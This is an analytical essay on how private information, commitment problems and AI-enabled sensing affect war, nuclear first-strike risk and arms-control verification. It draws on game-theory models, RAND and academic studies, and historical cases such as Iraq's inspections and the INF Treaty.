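Fey and Ramsay prove that a procedure that guarantees peace has to give resolute and reluctant states the same settlement on average. Otherwise, reluctant states would imitate resolute ones. A resolute state can therefore expect a better settlement than a reluctant one only if the procedure leaves some risk of war.

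A state that expects to profit from that risk may therefore reject arbitration. In the example of A's two demands, A expected 0.65 from the bold demand when it thought B was equally likely to be resolute or reluctant. A resolute B would accept no less than 0.4, so a settlement that guarantees peace can give A at most 0.6. A would accept arbitration if the only alternative were war, but if it can choose how to bargain, it will make the bold demand, which leads to war half the time.

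Private information about strength is harder to deal with than private information about willingness to suffer. Fey and Ramsay give the example of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight, but they didn't know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. A's prospects in a war are worse if B is secretly stronger, but not if B is secretly more willing to suffer. So when the private information is about strength, neither side can work out what war is worth to it without knowing the other's secret.

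Suppose A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own type. The table shows A's chance of winning.

| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A is strong | 50% | 80% |
| A is weak | 20% | 50% |

A strong A expects to win 65 percent of the time, the average of 50 and 80, and a strong B expects the same for itself. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, each strong type needs at least 0.55 to accept peace. As before, a procedure that guarantees peace has to give weak types as much as strong ones on average, or the weak would pretend to be strong. It would therefore have to give each side at least 0.55, for a total of 1.1, when there is only 1 to divide. So no procedure can guarantee peace, even though two strong states that knew they were both strong would agree to split the prize in half.

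In this example, a guarantee is possible only if the combined costs of war reach 0.3, the amount by which the two strong types' chances add up to more than 100 percent. If those costs are only 0.2, an outside power could make up the difference by adding 0.1 to the prize, perhaps as aid. Fey and Ramsay warn that when the costs of war are low, the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

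A good mediator might still reduce the risk in this case, even though no procedure can eliminate it. The proof also assumes that private information comes out only through what the states choose to say or do. An AI arbitrator that relied only on what the two governments told it would face the same limit as a human one, however clever or impartial it was. An AI with its own satellites or access to inspections could do better because it could assess each side's strength without relying on their honesty.

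Monitoring could secure peace without revealing everything. Suppose both sides trust it and it reveals most hidden strength, so that the remaining secrets can raise a strong state's chance of beating a weak one only to 65 percent instead of 80. Each strong state then expects to win 57.5 percent of the time and wants at least 47.5 percent of what is in dispute. Two strong states together want 95 percent, so an arbitrator can guarantee peace by giving each side half.

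Human mediation is an old practice, and Oman carried messages between the United States and Iran before the 2026 war. Kreps's shared simulator is still a proposal, and Fey and Ramsay's arbitrator is part of a mathematical argument. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with a real arbitrator's data, and some states would still prefer to gamble.

### Disclosure with conditions

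A strong state can sometimes prove its strength instead of asking a rival to trust an estimate. In many models, this option is enough to reveal how strong each state is, through a process economists call unraveling. The strongest states prove their strength because they gain by it. The next strongest then do the same to avoid being mistaken for weaker ones, and so on, until rivals take silence as a sign of weakness.

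Unraveling can fail when proving one fact also reveals another that a rival could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country could admit inspectors to prove that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn the location of its weak point. Without the inspection, a rival would have to guess between two places, and a wrong guess would be bad enough to deter a surprise attack.

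The strong country might prefer war to an inspection that proves its strength. Suppose a strong B would win 60 percent of the time, so fighting is worth 0.5 to it after subtracting 0.1 for its losses. If an inspection proved B's strength, A would offer 0.5. But A could then attack B's weak point, and B would lose another 0.2, leaving it with 0.3. B therefore does better to refuse the inspection. If A thinks B is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong B fights.

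DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each side's disclosure depend on what the other has committed to do. B's computer program would release the proof only if A's program was committed to offering 0.5 and leaving the weak point alone.

The idea builds on earlier work about programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two players each submit a program that chooses to cooperate or betray, and each player does better if their program betrays, no matter what the other program does. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to a different one.

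DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information to such games. They prove that suitable programs can achieve any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others tried to punish it. These outcomes include ones that avoid war, but also many others, so the two sides would still have to agree on one. The programs also have to avoid a loop in which each waits for the other to commit first, and the paper includes a design that does this.

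DiGiovanni and Clifton write that these abilities are "inaccessible to current systems" and present the theory as an upper limit on cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that conditional commitments can achieve more than unconditional ones but are much harder to build. Between states, the hardest part would probably be making A's promise binding. A program can be designed to leave B's weak point alone, but A's generals would still know the location and could attack without using the program.

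Revealing less may be more practical. If inspectors could confirm B's strength without learning its weak point, B could safely admit them, and A wouldn't need to promise anything. Some existing and proposed arms inspection methods are designed to provide this kind of limited proof.

### Signals of restraint

Even if two rivals agreed on an estimate of their present strength, neither could tell from it what the other would do with greater power later. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If American intentions are harmless and rivals just don't know it, the problem is only one of information, and a convincing signal could solve it. If the United States might be tempted to threaten them once it had the power, there is also a commitment problem, and it would have to change its own future incentives.

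Spending money is a poor way to prove good intentions, because an aggressive government gains more from looking harmless than a restrained one does. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a restrained government. It is worth 60 to an aggressive one, because that government also expects to gain 50 later by dominating its rivals. The aggressive government would therefore match any sum the restrained one would spend on reassurance, so this kind of costly signal wouldn't help rivals tell the two apart.

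A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise may work better. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 50 to restrain an aggressive government. Public pledges create such a penalty by putting a country's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States if it had overwhelming power. A new president could also have different goals, and the same president's goals could change once domination became possible.

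Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But if AI made the United States vastly richer, losing the chips might hardly matter. The United States might also take them back by force, though it would have to do so while attacking the rival, since the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed the attack.

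This arrangement is speculative, as are Patell and Guest's proposals for weapons that can fire only in response to aggression and for systems that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets after a first strike. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree now to give up so much control. They also describe less drastic steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI developers train their models to follow, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over first strikes.

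States have tried some weaker forms of restraint. The United States pledged in the UN Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty, and during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to use nuclear weapons, though Shanahan notes that this is not binding. Patell and Guest list bills from 2014, 2021 and 2023 that would have revised the law on war powers to bind American presidents more firmly, but none passed.

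Weak signals may still be useful, because a rival doesn't have to be certain of American restraint to decide against war. In the earlier two-year example, A preferred peace as long as it put the chance of a damaging shift in power below 20 percent. Suppose A thinks B has a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and a 60 percent chance of using it against A if it does. The combined risk is 30 percent, so A attacks. If several modest measures cut the 60 percent to 30, the combined risk falls to 15 percent, and A does not attack.

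The same measures could also have the opposite effect. A rival might infer from new rules for AI-designed weapons that the United States expects to have them soon. If A raised its estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage from 50 to 80 percent, the combined risk would be 24 percent, and A would attack despite believing B had become more restrained.

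## Could exposing nuclear forces invite a first strike?

Better information about a rival often makes a settlement easier to reach, but knowing where its nuclear weapons are could make war more likely. Even a much stronger country has little to gain from attacking a nuclear power that can retaliate. Retaliation depends on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, and many of these weapons survive only because no enemy can find them. An enemy that could find them using AI might consider a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them.

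The locations of nuclear weapons are more dangerous to reveal than their number. Corona satellite photographs calmed fears by letting analysts count a rival's missiles, but such photographs may also show bomber crews where the missiles are.

### The fear of being struck first

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides can end up in a fight neither wants. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot in case the other shoots first. Each knows the other is thinking this way, which gives both more reason to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

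The danger depends on how much a side gains by going first. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage from a surprise nuclear attack, and 95 if it attacked first, because most of the rival's weapons would survive and strike back. It would suffer none if it waited and no attack came. The country then does better to attack only if it is more than 95 percent sure that the rival is about to attack. If AI lets whichever side goes first destroy most of the other's weapons, the side that attacks first might suffer only 20 units of damage. Each side would then attack if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of being attacked.

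Real governments would judge these outcomes differently, and neither side would know exactly how nervous the other was. Suppose that in a severe crisis 5 percent of governments would attack regardless of the risk they saw. Another 10 percent would attack if they saw more than a 4 percent chance of being attacked, another 20 percent if they saw more than 12 percent, and the remaining 65 percent if they saw more than 30 percent. The reckless 5 percent already exceed the 4 percent threshold, so the most nervous governments attack too and the risk rises to 15 percent. That exceeds the next threshold and raises the risk to 35 percent, at which point everyone attacks. If all the weapons were secure, only the reckless 5 percent would attack at these levels of risk, and the risk would stay at 5 percent.

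This is a commitment problem, like the earlier example of two states that could each gain by attacking without warning. If rivals told each other more about where their weapons are, they would make it worse. But information about readiness can help, as satellite pictures did during the Cuban missile crisis. In the example with the 20 percent threshold, monitoring would preserve the peace if it kept each side's estimate of the chance of an imminent attack at 5 percent. However, the same satellites and AI may reveal both what a rival's forces are doing and where to hit them.

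### How an exposed country might react

Geist and Lohn (2018) raised this worry in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* after three RAND workshops in which nuclear and AI experts considered the years up to 2040. They wrote that a system for tracking and targeting launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing." They also suggested that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. One reason could be that the rival would still have some weapons and would strongly fear losing them.

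Russia may already have reacted to this fear. According to Geist and Lohn, Moscow planned around 2000 to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large missiles in silos. Russian leaders then began to worry that the United States would be able to find the mobile ones, and they invested in the Sarmat, a new silo-based missile with several warheads. Without a special defense system, a Sarmat silo would probably not survive an attack, so Russia would be under pressure to launch the missiles before American warheads arrived.

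Launching on warning protects missiles from destruction but makes false alarms much more dangerous. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. A country whose forces can survive an attack can wait to see whether anything explodes, while one whose forces can't may have to launch within minutes. If the second country has one serious false alarm every ten years, and its officers recognize 95 percent of them in time, it runs a 1 in 200 risk each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake, or about 14 percent over 30 years.

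A country might also let more people launch its weapons, so that an attack on its leaders would not prevent retaliation. The Soviet system Perimetr would have passed launch authority to field commanders if the leadership stopped responding, though accounts differ on how it worked. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear strike destroys the country. Such arrangements make a disarming strike less attractive, but they also create more ways for a launch to happen by mistake.

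Even spreading out the weapons has risks. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment noted that mobile launchers have more accidents if they drive faster to avoid detection. Forces that send fewer radio messages are harder to find, but their commanders have less control over them.

### Silos and mobile launchers

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, makes the best-known case that nuclear weapons are becoming easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Their summary of the article, International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, argues that accurate missiles have made concrete silos less protective and that better sensors are making weapons harder to hide. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened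 silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo and failures are independent, two warheads would destroy it 99 percent of the time and three would destroy it 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker that aimed three at each of 200 silos would have about an 82 percent chance of destroying them all. But AI adds little to this danger, because silos don't move and satellites have photographed them for decades.

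The target country may also launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, since a land-based missile takes up to half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* therefore lists preventing a launch on warning as one of an attacker's tasks. The attacker would need faster weapons or some way to disable the launch.

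AI could make a bigger difference against mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. As early as the late 1980s, American researchers tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data on Soviet mobile missiles into targeting plans for B-2 bombers. Yet in the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing have since made mobile launchers much harder to hide.

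Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China displays its launchers in parades, providing pictures that can train an image-recognition model. By going through the satellite images and signals faster, AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb.

Faster image analysis could greatly reduce the area in which a mobile launcher might be hiding. Suppose a launcher can travel at 40 miles an hour, analysts take 35 minutes to find it in a new satellite image, and a missile takes 25 minutes to reach it. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 40 miles of where the satellite saw it, an area of about 5,000 square miles. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area shrinks to about 940 square miles. Even instant analysis would leave about 870, because the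 missile would still take 25 minutes to arrive. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further, but a launcher that drove twice as fast would have four times the area to hide in.

Countries can also interfere with the search cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys, parking launchers in tunnels, and moving them at night or under cloud. In a crisis they could attack the satellites, although the rival might take that as the start of a war.

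The 2026 war with Iran gives some idea of what it takes to find mobile weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones overhead found and destroyed them. This contest lasted months. A disarming strike would require finding every nuclear launcher at nearly the same time, and American drones would be in much more danger over Russia or China than over Iran.

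### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. During the Cold War, the United States listened for Soviet submarines with a fixed network called SOSUS. At its best, SOSUS could locate a submarine only to within about 60 miles, according to Finabel (2026), a European military research organization. Aircraft then had to search a circle of more than 11,000 square miles, nearly the size of Belgium.

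But submarines have not always been safe. Lieber and Press note that for some periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of water, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic.

AI might help a navy find submarines by combining faint evidence from many sensors. Sonar picks up a submarine's sound, magnetic detectors respond to its steel hull, and satellite radar might detect the tiny changes it makes in the waves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests placing sensors in narrow passages to detect submarines on their way to sea. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer network that China is building across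 the western Pacific, from the seabed to space. The network could make the region more dangerous for American submarines, but those that carry nuclear missiles have tens of millions of square miles of other ocean to hide in.

*Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez, 2026), the most recent major assessment, concludes that a threat to missile submarines is "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. Sanchez examined technologies including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for sounds without sending any out, improved detection, and only gradually.

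AI changes quickly, and over decades it might help to invent a kind of sensor that nobody has thought of. But Sanchez's conclusion depends less on AI staying weak than it may seem, because even excellent software needs a signal to analyze. Navies can also use the same technology to protect their submarines. Russian and Chinese missile submarines tend to stay close to home, where underwater sensors could warn them of approaching hunters.

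### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is that probability raised to the 100th power. The last column of the table shows the result for a country with 10 launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
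|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

An attacker that destroyed 95 percent of these launchers could still expect about five to fire back, though the same success rate against tanks would be a triumph. If each launcher carries one warhead and missile defenses stop 80 percent of the warheads fired, each launcher has a 1 percent chance of surviving and getting its warhead through. The attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation then rises from 0.6 percent to 37 percent. The same defenses would help much less against a submarine, which can carry as many as 200 warheads.

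The calculation assumes independent failures, but an attacker might use one AI system to find all the launchers, so one mistake could affect every target. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the system works properly, in which case the attack has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher. There is a 10 percent chance that the target country has learned to fool the system, in which case each launcher has a 50 percent chance of surviving. On average, the attack still destroys about 95 percent of launchers, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 percent to about 81 percent. There is also a 10 percent chance that around 50 survive, which would be practically impossible if failures were independent.

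Correlated errors therefore make both complete success and disaster more likely. They also set a limit that the attacker can't overcome with more weapons, because sending a second warhead to each target helps if the first malfunctions but not if both are going to the wrong place.

Decoys also make the task harder. Suppose the country hides its 100 launchers among 900 decoys. An attacker that can't tell them apart has to hit all 1,000. AI could let it use far fewer warheads by picking out the real launchers. But if the AI has just a 1 percent chance of mistaking each real launcher for a decoy, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100, even if every weapon hits its target.

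Some strategists don't think an attacker needs complete success. Winter-Levy explained that American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Most academic experts on nuclear strategy disagree because they think even a few surviving weapons would do so much harm that the attacker would gain nothing meaningful. In peacetime they are probably right, since no ordinary dispute is worth losing five cities. But a leader convinced that a nuclear attack was coming might see a choice between facing 100 missiles and facing five. A 95 percent success rate would then be a strong reason to strike first.

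### Could an attacker ever be confident enough?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to give any country high confidence in a disarming strike against well-prepared nuclear forces. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work as planned. The attacker also could not rehearse the strike against the real target, whereas air traffic controllers run their own very complex system every day and can learn from mistakes.

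The amount of testing needed is a serious obstacle. For 95 percent confidence that a system misses no more than one launcher in 1,000, an attacker would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a miss. It could practice on its own launchers, but it would still have to guess how the rival would move and disguise its weapons in a crisis. A cyberattack on a rival's nuclear communications would also be hard to test, because a trial on the real network might look like the start of a war.

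Fearon draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which makes a stronger claim. Geist argues that combining the reports of many sensors to find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers, and that decoys can make the problem as hard as the defender likes. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. As with deception in conventional war, the mathematical limit applies only to the hardest cases. Fearon's point about testing is harder to answer, because a faster computer would not provide the missing trials.

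A country that feared exposure would have many other options. It could isolate its nuclear control systems more strictly from outside networks and print random code tables for its commanders. The political scientist Andrew Lim suggested to Fearon that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. A more desperate government could hide nuclear weapons in orbit, on the seabed or inside the rival's own country. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself, partly because it is concerned about American missile defenses.

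These options support Fearon's claim that AI won't end nuclear deterrence, but some of them would make the world more dangerous. A bomb hidden near an enemy city could explode by accident, and its discovery could start the war it was supposed to deter. Fearon accepts that restoring a second-strike force may bring new risks. He thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely. He sees a greater danger in mutual fear during an intense crisis or at the start of a war, the situation Schelling described.

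Pimpale does not share this confidence, and argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, arguing that a country with a large technological lead could probably carry out such a strike but could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk.

The risk of a first strike depends largely on whether the attacker's AI improves faster than the rival can adapt. Covering an ocean with sensors would take years, and the rival would see it happening. But better software for analyzing existing satellite images could arrive quickly and without any visible sign. Mobile launchers are therefore more likely than submarines to become vulnerable before their owner notices. Even then, the attacking government would need time to test the software and change its plans,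 and its leader would have to trust the software. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy for the 80,000 Hours interview, doubted that a president would accept an AI system's supposed locations for all of China's nuclear weapons without question.

### When a false belief is enough

A country needs to be nearly certain of destroying its rival's nuclear weapons before it strikes first, but the rival may react to a much smaller chance of losing them. Suppose AI gives one country a 37 percent chance of destroying all its rival's weapons. Its leaders would almost certainly not try, because they would probably suffer nuclear retaliation. But the rival's leaders would see a 37 percent chance of losing their entire deterrent in an attack. They might prepare to launch on warning and give field commanders more authority, even though nobody was planning to attack them.

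The rival might do the same if it only believed the figure was 37 percent and the true figure were zero. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how fast AI is actually advancing. He is writing mainly about attacks on AI projects, but the editors apply his point to nuclear weapons and warn that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first."

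The risk of a first strike doesn't depend only on what AI can really do, because governments may act on mistaken beliefs about it. Geist and Lohn report that Russia and China already appear to believe the United States is trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Governments have made serious mistakes about new technology before. According to AI Frontiers, many leaders before the First World War thought railways and fast-firing artillery favored the attacker, when they actually favored the defender, and this mistake encouraged them to move quickly.

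But fear alone would not make an attack sensible, because a country that believed its weapons were vulnerable would still face retaliation if it used them first, unless it could also disarm its rival. So a false belief that weapons are vulnerable seems more likely to cause a war through dispersal, delegation and false alarms than through a deliberate attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly predicts that states that trust their second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems, while those that fear losing them may accept less human control.

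A country that wrongly believed its nuclear forces were exposed would be hard to reassure. If the United States could find Russia's launchers, it would have reason to hide this, because Russia would otherwise start moving them differently. If it couldn't find them, it might still want Russia to think it could. Geist and Lohn note that a country can win concessions in a crisis without using or even mentioning such an ability, as long as its rival fears that the ability exists. Russia would therefore learn very little from an American denial, whether or not it was true.

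The experts at the RAND workshops also disagreed about the technical facts. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on realistic AI-generated fakes, thought states would always be able to fool the tracking systems. If well-informed experts disagree about this, two hostile governments can hardly count on agreeing.

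### Large and small arsenals

The danger is greatest for countries with few weapons. In the table, an attacker that destroys each launcher with 95 percent probability has almost no chance of destroying all of a force of 100, but a 60 percent chance of destroying all of a force of 10. If the attacker also has missile defenses that stop 80 percent of surviving warheads, its chance of escaping retaliation from the smaller force rises to 90 percent. Countries with small arsenals are also likely to be poorer, with fewer kinds of launcher and less money for decoys and submarines.

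Lieber and Press argue that when weapons were easy to hide, two countries could reduce their arsenals without making either vulnerable. They conclude that as sensors and conventional weapons improve, further cuts could make a disarming strike more tempting, because an attacker would have fewer targets to find. The argument is weaker if a treaty removes the most exposed weapons and leaves the submarines, though Lieber and Press reply that no kind of launcher is safe forever.

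A small arsenal can still deter an attack. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon argues that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by the Japanese defense research institute NIDS, describes an optimistic school of thought in which even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. An attacker with a 60 percent chance of destroying all 10 of an enemy's launchers would still face a 40 percent chance that at least one survives, and few leaders would accept those odds to settle an ordinary dispute.

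If a war had already begun and American leaders thought North Korea was about to launch, they might strike rather than wait, even with only a 60 percent chance of stopping every missile. North Korea's leaders would know this, and because they have only a few launchers, they would have more reason than Russia or China to fire early. The United States might also use conventional weapons, which would make its threat more believable and give North Korea even more cause for alarm.

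China is in between, with about 600 warheads to the American 3,700, and it has both mobile launchers and submarines. An American system that could find a handful of North Korean launchers would fall far short of what it would take to disarm China. But as Geist and Lohn observe, China and Russia fear that technology the United States develops to track a minor power's mobile missiles could eventually threaten their own. Even if the United States promised to use it only against North Korea, the same software could analyze pictures of Chinese roads.

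## Can states be monitored without being exposed?

China might accept the United States knowing exactly how many mobile missile launchers China has, but not where they are at every moment. Counting launchers usually requires finding them, however, so it is hard to reveal only the number. Arms control has faced this problem for about a century, because a state that accepts a limit on its weapons has to let its rival check them, and much of what the rival learns could also help it fight a war.

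Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because the monitoring needed to verify an agreement would leave them exposed. Arms races are puzzling for the same reason as war, because both sides end up worse off than if they had reached an agreement. Fear of secret cheating seems to explain arms races, but it leaves open why states refuse inspections that could end that fear. Inspectors can visit a missile factory, even though they can't observe a leader's resolve.

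### Why there may be no right amount of inspection

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm in secret, and state A can respond by attacking or by arming too. In a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives B better terms in return. A's chance of catching cheating must be high enough to deter B. But A must not learn so much about B's weaknesses from monitoring that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

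Suppose a deal gives two states, A and B, half each of what they dispute, and B would rather arm openly than accept less. Arming in secret would gain B 0.3 if A missed it and lose B 0.1 if A noticed, so B will cheat unless A has at least a 75 percent chance of catching it. A's satellites and spies would catch it only 25 percent of the time, so A asks for inspections.

The inspectors would also see how B defends its bases. Suppose A starts with a 50 percent chance of winning a war and gains 3 points for every 10-point increase in the chance of detection. Raising detection from 25 to 75 percent would then raise A's chance of winning to 65 percent. If A's losses from fighting equal 10 percent of what is in dispute, war would be worth 55 percent of it to A, so A would do better to attack than to keep its half. B is safe from attack only if detection stays below about 58 percent, which is too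 low to stop B from cheating.

A deal becomes possible if the inspectors learn less about things other than what they are there to detect. If each 10 points of detection added only 1 point to A's chance of winning, 75 percent detection would make war worth 0.45 to A, less than its half share. A deal is also possible without inspectors if A's own satellites are good enough.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, however tempting it was to cheat. If B started to arm, A would see it at once and be no worse off than if they had never made a deal. Until then, both would have saved the cost of an arms race. Detection wouldn't have to be perfect, because B would also lose something if the deal ended.

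The model also helps explain which limits are easiest to check. A ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the rival has none. A limit on making nuclear material is easier to check than one on building bombs, because making the material takes large plants that are hard to disguise. Turning it into bombs is quicker and could happen at many military bases under cover of ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to see far more.

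### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also ran his personal security, and the inspectors wanted to search for weapons in the palaces where he lived. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

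American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. But Iraq had reason to keep inspectors out of the palaces whether or not it had weapons, so the refusal was weak evidence.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. This conclusion is probably too strong. Inspectors returned in late 2002 with wide access, including to palaces, and found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs, but the United States still invaded. By then its leaders may have wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

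The trade-off also helps explain why, between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers were enough to expose cheating. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused to admit them, partly because its navy warned that they would find dangerously low stocks of war material. British ministers also worried that France, which relied on Britain's promise of help against Germany, might stop believing it after seeing "the nakedness of the land."

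During the Cold War, a 1964 proposal to freeze nuclear forces failed. Similar talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count missiles in fixed silos without inspectors.

Satellites could not reliably track smaller missiles on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of any Soviet missile site at any time, but then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. Negotiators later settled on much narrower access, with a sensor at the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether each missile leaving was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Both sides knew some cheating might go undetected, but judged the risk small enough to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

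Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A state's military secrets may therefore be worth less to its enemies than its armed forces claim.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races but doesn't show how much of them the trade-off caused. Internal documents in which officials weighed inspections against secrecy are better evidence, although far more of these documents are American and British than Soviet.

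### Why better sensors do not settle the matter

States check treaties with "exactly the same" instruments they use to gather intelligence, according to SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, so new technology may not make arms control steadily easier. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, proposes judging a new technology by how much a state can see without its rival's help, whether the state can prove what it is and isn't collecting, and how the technology affects hiding.

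It is fairly easy to prove that a fixed camera pointed at a factory gate records only what was agreed, because both sides know what is in view. It is harder to prove that an inspector's drone filmed only the weapons covered by the treaty. AI makes such proof harder still, because it can draw new conclusions from old data. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a state has to consider what a rival might learn from stored records with future AI as well as today's.

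AI could therefore help or prevent the deal in the earlier example. If it improved A's analysis of satellite images enough for A to catch cheating 55 percent of the time on its own, inspectors would have to add only 20 percentage points of detection. Assuming the images themselves gave A no help in a war, the inspections would raise A's chance of winning to 56 percent and make war worth 0.46, so the deal would hold. But if AI also let A learn twice as much from every inspection, A's chance of winning would rise to 62 percent and war would be worth 0.52, so there would be no deal.

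Information that state A collects without state B's consent doesn't make B less willing to sign a treaty, because B is exposed whether or not it signs. But the information can make B's nuclear weapons easier to destroy, so better satellites could make a disarming strike more tempting as well as making a treaty easier to check.

### How treaties limit what each side sees

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, let the two rivals check each other's nuclear forces while keeping their most important secrets. The two countries told each other how many missiles and bombers were at each base, but published only broad totals. Inspectors could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year. At a missile base, they could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. They could also check a submarine's missiles in port without learning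 where it went at sea.

The two countries also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites, a rule that Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* traces to the agreements of the early 1970s. The countries never fully settled which satellites the rule protects. Gleason (2020) notes that it might cover GPS satellites, because they carry detectors for nuclear explosions. This vagueness let both governments protect their satellites without describing them. But a country that shot down a GPS satellite during a war could claim it was attacking a navigation system, not a treaty monitor.

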